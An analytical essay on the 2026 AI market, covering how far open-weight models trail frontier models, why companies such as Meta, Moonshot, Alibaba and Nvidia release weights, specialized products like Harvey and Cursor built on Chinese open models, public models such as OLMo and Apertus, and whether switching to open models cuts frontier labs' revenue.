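Buyers also give up some capability. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail frontier models in 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different things.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Comparisons of single models are much less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). But the index gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week.

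Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Raschka looks for the first closed model on public sale that reached an open-weight model's score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had been at that level for 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Launch-day figures therefore understate the lag, which keeps growing until the next strong open-weight release. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind in January 2025.

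A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June it scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. On Raschka's index in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No one can yet know how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

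Closed labs also have models for some time before they sell them. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if the model behind Fable 5 had finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic would have had it for 114 days before release. The lag behind labs' private models could therefore be nearly four months longer than the public figures. This matters a great deal for who leads the race but very little for customers, who can't buy an unreleased model.

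Cloutier and colleagues, who mostly ran their own tests, reach the most optimistic conclusion about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras, based on new abilities in the best models, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, the open model Kimi K2.6 overtook the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

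Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the last halving depends on which closed model they start from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass it, so starting from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving. Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 on their composite score, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's better software around the model, and point out that developers can train for public tests by building practice tasks that closely resemble them.

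A 2026 LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this kind of training makes a big difference. For each benchmark, the analysis set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The analysis also found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. This doesn't necessarily contradict the halving, because Cloutier and colleagues measured only how long open models took to match each era's first leading model.

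The private tests may make the lag look somewhat longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can make a model perform slightly worse. Buyers who choose an independent host run the same risk, so part of this error reflects performance they would actually lose. The authors suspect that the lag is even longer on everyday work than on private tests, because closed labs learn from more customers, though they call this speculation.

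The lag also differs between abilities. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They trail by about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of software tasks that models can finish. The longest task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If a closed model succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks, an open one should do equally well on tasks of about seven hours.

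Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag for common tasks that resemble public tests. Buyers with unusual or very long tasks should probably expect a lag of about eight months.

### Models for an ordinary computer

All these figures are for the strongest open-weight models, which need servers like those in the worked example. A top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a thirtieth of what Amazon Ergo needs at one byte per parameter. Developers can store each parameter in less than a byte, with some loss of quality, but no realistic amount of compression fits a model that size onto one card.

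In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on such a card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. A newer forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) is less encouraging. It predicts that a single RTX 5090 will reach the level of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind closed models when yaroslavvb measured it, so a home user would then have the equivalent of a closed model from about 21 months earlier. A laptop without such a card can only run much smaller models and would be further behind.

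How much this matters depends on the work. A model that could summarise a report or write a routine letter last year can still do so, however much frontier models have improved since. One programmer on LessWrong had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that was small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The smaller model automated much of the dull work, and its mistakes forced the programmer to keep reading and understanding the code.

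## Why do companies give model weights away?

A programmer who runs a Qwen model on a gaming card pays Alibaba nothing, although Alibaba spent money to train the model and released it for anyone to use. Some critics of switching to open-weight models argue that companies release models to compete in the AI race, so using one helps a competitor in that race. Whether they are right depends on what each company gains from a release and how much of that gain comes from people who never pay.

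### Cheap models help sell other things

Two products are complements if each makes the other more useful, as printers and ink do. A company that sells one of them gains when the other gets cheaper.

Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (Lü, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is $5.2 billion a year, or about four days of sales at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate. If the models raised its chip sales by just over 1%, the extra revenue would match the expense. Lü thinks they attract more developers, who then treat Nvidia's hardware as the standard to build for.

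Nvidia may also give models away to protect its chip sales. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) points out that a few giant AI companies can afford to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do, but smaller ones can't. Nvidia doesn't need the closed labs to fail, since it sells chips to the makers of both closed and open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the world needs both kinds at the frontier.

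Meta earns its money from advertising in apps such as Facebook and Instagram, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta needed the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". He has also said that releasing Meta's Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

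A lab that sells access to its models can lose revenue by giving one away. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a home computer. Patience (2026) argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that this cost Meta almost no revenue, because it was never likely to sell much access to a model of that size. Meta also pays nothing when people run the model on their own hardware. Patience expects Glimmer to push down prices for simple work such as sorting and summarising text, but not for the hardest tasks.

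Meta says it gives weights away for the sake of independence and to spread power more widely. Analysts such as Lü suggest that it also wants to reduce what rivals can charge, though rivals lose the same sales whether or not Meta intends it. Meta does give up usage data from downloaded copies, and it values such data enough to offer developers a steep discount on its own service if they let it train on their prompts.

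### Selling a service around a free model

Moonshot sells access to the same Kimi models it gives away. Its daily sales rose at least sixfold after it launched Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, and news of the rise appeared on 27 July, the day it was due to publish the weights. The new customers were therefore paying for a model that nobody could download yet, so the rise doesn't show that releasing weights increases sales. The promise of weights may have reassured some of them, since they could move to another host if Moonshot raised its prices. But K3's strong results and its price of $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, probably explain much more of the rise.

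Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it was short of computing capacity, Yicai reported. Publishing the weights may have solved this problem, since other hosts can serve the customers Moonshot can't, though they can also undercut its prices.

Some developers use licence terms to recover part of that lost income. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that several require large companies to get a separate licence, which lets the developer negotiate a share of what hosts earn. Meta put such a term in the licence for Muse Spark Open, a far larger model released in October. A company needs an agreement with Meta if it deploys the model in its products and its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month.

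Buyers who want to keep their money from reaching developers should therefore check the licence. Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition, so companies that host it don't have to pay Meta.

### What unpaid users contribute

Alibaba said in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, the site where most developers share models, counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026. These figures are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly.

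Derivatives, the modified versions that outsiders publish, are better evidence of interest. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted about half as many, 151,448, but that was still well above Google's 82,506. Developers added about 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

Of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in a separate dataset from Hugging Face, 70% were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. An adapter normally works only with the model its author trained it on, so each one gives its users a reason to stay with Qwen. Another 21% were versions developers had trained further on their own examples, and 7% were compressed versions.

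Alibaba gets this work for free and can study whatever proves popular. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares openness to outsourcing, in which a developer leaves part of the work to other firms and may keep some control over them. A programmer who learns Qwen at home may also recommend it at work, and the employer may then pay Alibaba to run it on its cloud.

Free models don't automatically become popular, though. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that in early 2026 Qwen dominated and few people had adopted models from Z.ai, MiniMax or Moonshot. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability.

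Adoption may also help a developer raise money, since download counts give investors some evidence of demand. This motive is plausible but poorly documented, and paying customers surely impress investors more. Investors' own interest in open models is clearer. Lü notes that venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back many start-ups that can't afford to train a large model and need one to build on.

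A private user who downloads a model and publishes nothing contributes very little to any of this, and considerably less than a firm that shares its adapters or tells other firms which models it uses.

### When does openness pay?

A developer that publishes more may attract users but also make it easier for them to leave later. Xu, Wang and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026). In their economic model, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be. A customer, such as a firm building an office assistant, chooses how much work to put into adapting the developer's AI model. Later a rival offers another AI model, and the customer stays or switches.

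Openness makes a developer's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages customers to use it. But it also makes switching easier, because customers can reuse some of the published tools and settings with a rival's model. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because staff have learned how it behaves and would have to start again with the second.

A simplified version shows the logic. Let *x* be the experience the customer has built up, and *λ* the saving that each unit of experience brings if the customer stays. Let *a* be the rival's advantage when the developer publishes nothing, and *k* the further advantage the rival gains when the developer publishes everything. If *ω* is openness, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, the customer stays when

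*λx* ≥ *a* + *kω*.

The developer keeps the customer only if its openness is at most (*λx* − *a*)/*k*. The table calculates this limit using invented numbers, with *a* = 2 and *k* = 10. The strategy names come from the paper.

| Strategy | *λ* | *x* | Licence fee | Openness | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.3 | 5 | High | 1 | Leaves |
| Defend | 0.6 | 5 | High | 0.1 | Stays |
| Defend, with stronger learning | 1.0 | 5 | High | 0.3 | Stays |
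| Dominate | 1.2 | 8 | Low | 0.76 | Stays |

When experience matters little, the developer isn't willing to give up the revenue it would take to keep the customer. It opens its model fully to encourage use and charges a high fee until the customer leaves. When experience matters enough to make the customer worth keeping, the developer publishes less to avoid helping the rival. When experience matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee. The customer then uses the model more and gains more experience, so the developer can publish more without losing the customer.

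In the model, a law requiring full openness could also backfire. A developer charging a low fee would expect to lose the customer anyway, so it would raise the fee, and the customer might then do less with the AI model than before. The law might not backfire if customers can apply their experience with one AI model to another.

They may well be able to. ChinaTechNews.com describes companies that combine models from several developers, and quotes the head of one software firm as seeing "zero loyalty" among customers. That would make *λ* small and favour Harvest. Kimi K3, which has public weights and a high price for a Chinese model, looks a little like Harvest. But ChinaTechNews.com also reports that Chinese firms accept thin margins to become the default choice, which is closer to Dominate.

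The theory assumes that the developer always charges for use, so it fits Muse Spark Open's terms for large companies better than a Qwen model on someone's laptop. It also doesn't cover a company like Nvidia that profits from another product. Still, it suggests that developers value users who pay little or nothing mainly as future customers. People who never intend to pay, and who could easily switch to another model, would be worth much less to them.

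### One model to sell and one to give away

Several companies publish the weights of one model and keep a better model closed. Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most advanced model, in October 2026 and kept the weights private. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Three days after the launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

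Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as a way to give everyone "access to the best models". That is hard to reconcile with Muse Wonder, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on standard tests. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2, an August model, with extra safety training. Meta already had version 1.3 when it released the open model.

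Meta does not yet earn much from holding back its best model. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either model, partly because it has no cloud business or sales force to sell Muse Wonder to companies. He also thinks the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. But Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, so it is plainly trying to compete at the frontier.

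Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but keep their best models closed. The open models can attract developers, and the companies can still charge for their best ones.

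### National rivalry and the July 2026 letter

Governments want their own country's models to spread, and companies appeal to that wish. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open models in August as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked the US government for support. His requests included fewer restrictions on training data and continued limits on chip exports. In the accompanying essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he attacked the belief that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power".

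The Chinese government's role is harder to establish. Artzi thinks an industrial policy probably lies behind the rise of China's open-model companies, because such a policy would fit the country's history of subsidising new industries. He stresses that outsiders can't tell how far these companies depend on state money.

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to expand access to computing. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open models on safety grounds.

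OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google signed within days. That left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

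In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubted the signatories' claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander found the statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's worry may be sincere, but Anthropic also has more to lose than most companies from free competitors.

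Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter didn't commit anyone to release a model. Its signatories recommended cheaper models for most work and frontier models for "genuine frontier problems", so they didn't present open models as a way to do without frontier models. A company's signature is therefore no evidence that it isn't competing in the frontier race.

### Which releases come from the race?

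Critics are right about most of the strongest open-weight models, which come from companies that are at the frontier or trying to reach it.

| Developer | What it gives away | What it sells | Trying to reach or stay at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Its strongest Kimi models | Access to the same models | Yes |
| Alibaba | More than 460 Qwen models | Cloud hosting and the closed Qwen4-Max | Yes |
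| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | Advertising | Yes, with Muse Wonder |
| Google and OpenAI | Gemma and gpt-oss | Access to stronger closed models | Yes |
| Nvidia | Open-weight models | Chips | It profits when others try |

Releases from outside the frontier race tend to be smaller. They include models from nonprofit and public developers, such as OLMo and Apertus, and the adapters and compressed versions that hobbyists share. A hobbyist's version of Qwen still adds a little to Qwen's popularity.

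But the motive for releasing a model doesn't determine how much one more user helps the developer. Moonshot and Meta would have published their models whether or not a particular person downloaded them, and one person's choice hardly affects how rival labs respond to the release. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer at home gives Meta one more download but no payment or usage data. Paying Moonshot, by contrast, directly funds a competitor in the race. A large firm that builds a product on Muse Spark Open may give Meta licence income. It may also give Meta publicity, because the licence requires the firm to display "Built with Muse", though Lambert says almost nobody complies with such terms.

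## Are specialized systems and publicly funded models outside the race?

Buyers who want to avoid Meta, Moonshot and the other companies competing at the frontier entirely could buy software built for one job or use a publicly funded model. Some of these options have very little connection to the race. But companies sell three kinds of product as specialized AI, and two of them start from a general-purpose model.

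| What the buyer gets | How it works | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow model | Learns one task, such as forecasting weather, and can do nothing else | Its developer, if it charges, and whoever supplies the chips |
| A retrained open-weight model | Starts as a general model, then trains further on examples from one field | The seller, the companies that train and host it, and sometimes the original developer |
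| An application built on a frontier model | Sends the user's request to a frontier model and presents the answer under the seller's name | The seller and a frontier lab |

One product can combine several of these, as the legal company Harvey and the coding company Cursor show.

### Harvey

Harvey sells AI for research, drafting and document review to large law firms. 凤凰网's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $11 billion in March 2026 and that OpenAI is one of its shareholders. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Harvey dropped its own legal model after general models such as OpenAI's o3 beat it on a legal test. It then relied on closed models from several labs.

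In 2026 Harvey went back to training models, this time starting from Chinese open-weight ones. It began with Z.ai's GLM-5.1, working with a company called Applied Compute. The model practised on legal assignments, and a second model graded its work against a checklist for each one. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that training raised the share of checklist points the model met from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model met every point on 12.6% of the 180 test assignments (about 23), up from 5.9% (about 11), though Opus 4.8 still did better on this measure. The grader was OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, so a frontier lab probably earned something even from this training.

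Harvey also trained the next version, GLM-5.2, and let it call Claude Fable 5 when a task looks hard, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*. Even rare calls can send Anthropic a lot of money, because Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. If Fable writes a fraction *f* of the output, Anthropic's share of the spending on output is

50*f* / (50*f* + 4.4(1 − *f*)).

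If Fable writes a tenth of the text, Anthropic receives 56% of the money, and if Fable writes a fiftieth, Anthropic receives 19%. Harvey hasn't said how often its model calls Fable, and Harvey's cost of running GLM-5.2 may differ from the list price.

In August Harvey announced Tenet, a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that it had trained with the inference provider Fireworks. Training took two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.2 million at the November median rent for the newest chips. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many legal assignments as the original Kimi K3. In Harvey's own post, Tenet came second on the main test and first only on a set of contract tasks, although 凤凰网 relays Harvey's claim that Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of legal tasks.

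Harvey announced Tenet as a research preview. That summer, it had added Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to its product. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey is therefore probably paying frontier labs indirectly. OpenAI also owns shares in Harvey, which become more valuable if Harvey prospers.

### Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. Its customers could choose models from several labs, so Cursor depended on Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In March 2026, Cursor released its own cheaper coding model, Composer 2. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's in-house test, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4.

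Cursor did not confirm that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until users found references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model had gone into the base model. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor did the rest, first training Kimi on a huge quantity of code, then having it attempt realistic programming jobs and rewarding good solutions.

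Moonshot probably earned something from this. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership", but it gave no terms. Anthropic could also earn from Composer's users. Cursor estimated that building a web browser entirely with GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000, while splitting the work between Composer and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339, with part of that going to Anthropic and none to OpenAI.

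Then a frontier company bought Cursor. SpaceX had merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and in June it agreed to pay $60 billion in stock for Cursor's parent company, Fortune (2026) reported. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, using trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, which Cursor says "capture real developer-agent interactions". Programmers who used Cursor to avoid the big labs had been supplying training data for a frontier model.

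Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, was still in service in early November. But Cursor has since announced on its website that it has become Grok Build, and the site describes a much larger model that Cursor and SpaceX are training from scratch. Anyone who pays for Composer now pays the owner of a frontier lab, even though Moonshot made the underlying model.

### What to ask the seller

A buyer should first ask which model produces the answers and which model that one was built from. Sellers often don't volunteer this. The law firm Steptoe notes that the seller of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, discloses that it runs on Claude but not which Claude model. Product names are even less informative. The names "Composer" and "Tenet" give no hint that the products are based on Kimi.

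Harvey's GLM-5.2 shows why buyers also need to ask whether a product ever passes work to another company's model, how often, and whether customers can turn this off. Firms covered by EU data protection law have some leverage, because a supplier needs their authorisation before it hands their personal data to another processor. Many suppliers publish a list of these processors, and Anthropic or OpenAI will appear on it if they handle such data. Buyers can test software that runs on their own computer by disconnecting the internet. If the software still responds to requests, it isn't sending those requests to a frontier lab.

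Last, a buyer can check who owns the seller and what it does with usage data. Either can change during a contract, as Cursor's customers discovered, so a large buyer could ask for the right to end the contract if a frontier lab acquires the seller.

### How well do small specialized models work?

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia made the best-known technical case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that a small model can learn to do well the few narrow operations that AI agents mostly repeat, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to run. They count most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small, and estimate that running one with 7 billion is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

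The proposed method is to record the requests an agent sends to its large model, remove sensitive information, and group similar requests. The developer then picks a small model for each group and trains it on those examples. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. A buyer who starts with a frontier model would pay the lab while collecting the examples, and may keep using the frontier model's answers as training data.

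Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of the requests in three open-source agents. They didn't build and test the replacements, so these figures are informed guesses. The remaining requests are also likely to be the longest and most expensive, so a lab would lose a smaller share of its revenue than of its requests. As a chipmaker, Nvidia also gains when cheap models spread.

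Harvey's tests provide newer evidence. Harvey and a company called Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100 million tokens of invented files so that it would remember a law firm's past cases. The trained model used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. Harvey says it did about as well as leading frontier models at a tenth of the cost per query. In another experiment, a version of GLM-5.2 trained to extract information from documents scored 3.6 points higher than the best alternatives on answers and 12.1 points higher on citations, also at about a tenth of the cost. GLM-5.2 is very large, so that result is better evidence for specialized models than for small ones.

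Training also helped with company takeovers, where lawyers search enormous collections of documents for hidden problems. No standard system met more than 43.8% of the checklist points. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% when software let it divide the documents among helper models, and 60.1% after it was trained to work that way. Harvey produced all these results itself, on tasks much like those it used for training.

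Every model scores lower in independent tests. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 met every requirement on 14.2% of Harvey's legal assignments, while GLM-5.2, without any legal training, scored 7.5% and tied with Opus 4.8. The scores are low partly because a model must meet all of an assignment's requirements, of which there are about 50. A model that met each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get a perfect mark on only 36% of assignments (0.98 to the power of 50).

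The rankings are also unstable. On a version of the test that Vals AI (2026) published on 19 November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5% of the assignments, at a listed cost of $19.37, and Mercury 3 passed the same share for 19 cents. Judging by the spacing of the scores, 5% is 12 assignments out of 240. That is too few to show that the cheap model is as good at legal work, but the equal scores are a good reason to try a cheap model before paying a hundred times as much.

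What happened to Harvey's first legal model suggests that a specialized model can lose its lead within a year or two. A buyer who wants to avoid frontier models may have to keep repeating the specialized training on newer open-weight models released by companies in the race.

### Tools instead of general intelligence

Narrow models avoid this dependence because they don't start from a language model. But some of the best come from a frontier lab. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its GraphCast forecasts the weather. In 2023 GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It needed less than a minute on a single chip to predict ten days of weather, and it has about 37 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a chatbot's.

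Scientists can download AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast without paying Google, though using them adds to DeepMind's reputation, which helps it recruit. Some tasks have alternatives. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which governments fund, has run its own AI forecasting model since February 2025 and publishes the weights. Using that model to forecast storms does practically nothing to support the frontier race.

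Some people want far more of AI to look like this. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, the generality to work in almost any field, and the autonomy to act without supervision. He calls systems with at most two of these properties "tools", such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow. He thinks tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines, while leaving humans in control. Eric Drexler made a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which many limited services together do what one general agent might.

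The main objection is economic. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts on its own will usually outperform one that waits for a person to approve each step, so companies that stick to tools will lose to those that build agents. Cursor's history fits this argument. Its first product completed the next few lines of code, and its later ones took on whole projects. After about four years, the specialized tool had become part of a general one, and Cursor described Grok 4.5 as the first model it had built "for more than software engineering".

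Aguirre argues that governments must prevent this because the market won't. He proposes legal limits on the computing used to train and run a model, and strict liability for the makers of systems that combine all three properties. He seems right that the pressure comes from the market. One firm can't remove its competitors' incentive to use agents by buying a narrow tool, though demand for such tools gives their developers a reason to keep making them. Tenet and Composer aren't tools in Aguirre's sense, because both are general models trained to work for long periods without help.

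### OLMo and Apertus

A few organisations train general language models but don't appear to be trying to win the race. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014, makes OLMo. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, make Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

Allen's fortune paid for most of Ai2's early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for Ai2 to build open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. Just over half of that money came from a company that owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gets no claim on OLMo, which anyone can use. Swiss taxpayers bear most of the cost of Apertus. Its developers trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, so public money reached Nvidia.

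Both models are well below the frontier. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one came close to a Qwen model of the same size from seven months earlier, after training on about a sixth as much text. The first Apertus, released in September 2025, had up to 70 billion parameters and did best on multilingual tests, where it matched some open-weight models. In October 2026 Lambert, who helped to train OLMo, wrote that if two new American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, were excluded, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. OLMo and Apertus must therefore have been worse than all of those Chinese models. They can still summarise and translate, and the smaller versions run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, but they are poor substitutes for a model like Fable on long programming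 jobs.

Users of OLMo or Apertus pay the developers nothing, and the developers have no closed model to sell later. Using these models mainly strengthens the case for public funding, since Ai2 and the Swiss universities can cite adoption when they ask for more.

However, Ai2 and the Swiss universities publish their methods, and frontier labs can read them. Other companies benefit from open research. AMD, the chipmaker that now owns part of Anthropic, used Ai2's published training data for its own model, Instella. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor credits published work for several training techniques, including a correction to how a model learns from groups of attempts and a method for updating a model while it is still working. Within months, Cursor was training Grok 4.5 with SpaceX.

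OLMo itself probably helps the leading labs much less than it helps the companies trying to catch up with them. In November 2024, Ai2 published a method for training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and many developers adopted it. But two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The leading labs have more computing power and data than Ai2, and they keep their best methods secret. Smaller developers and academic researchers don't have those advantages. Some of these researchers study how to make models safe and need to see what a model learned from.

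## When buyers switch, do frontier labs earn less?

If a firm spends $1.6 million a year on Claude Fable 5.2 and moves all that work to OLMo or a self-hosted Qwen model, Anthropic's revenue falls by $1.6 million a year. The effect of thousands of firms doing the same is harder to predict. Labs may cut prices to keep their other customers, who may then use more. People also give cheap models a lot of work that they would never have paid a frontier lab to do, so the spread of open-weight models is a poor measure of how much revenue the labs have lost.

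### One buyer and many buyers

One buyer is too small to change a lab's prices. When that buyer switches, the lab loses the payment but saves the cost of serving them, and that cost can be high when chips are scarce.

A large group of buyers can also push prices down. Suppose customers who account for a share *s* of a lab's sales leave. The lab cuts its prices by a share *d*, and the customers who stay increase their use by a share *g*. The lab's new revenue, as a fraction of the old, is

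(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*).

If a lab loses a tenth of its sales and nothing else changes, it keeps 90% of its revenue. If it also cuts prices by 20% to stop other customers from leaving, it keeps 72%, so the price cut costs it almost twice as much as the lost sales. The remaining customers would have to use 39% more tokens to restore the lab's original revenue. Patience makes the same point about open-weight models, which "don't need to win market share to set the price".

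### Do cheap models take customers from expensive ones?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. It publishes how many tokens each model processes.

For *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin collected these daily figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 and looked at how use of established models changed when a popular new one arrived. Much of the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted to its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on models from DeepSeek or OpenAI. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast Google model, soon had more use than any of the comparable models Fradkin tracked, but none of them lost use when it appeared. He suggests that it greatly expanded the market.

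If that is right, a cheap model can become very popular without taking much money from the makers of expensive ones. But the method can't rule out switching. OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day in those three months, so a model could have lost customers to Gemini and replaced them with newcomers. And all three releases Fradkin studied were closed models, and people may respond differently to open-weight ones.

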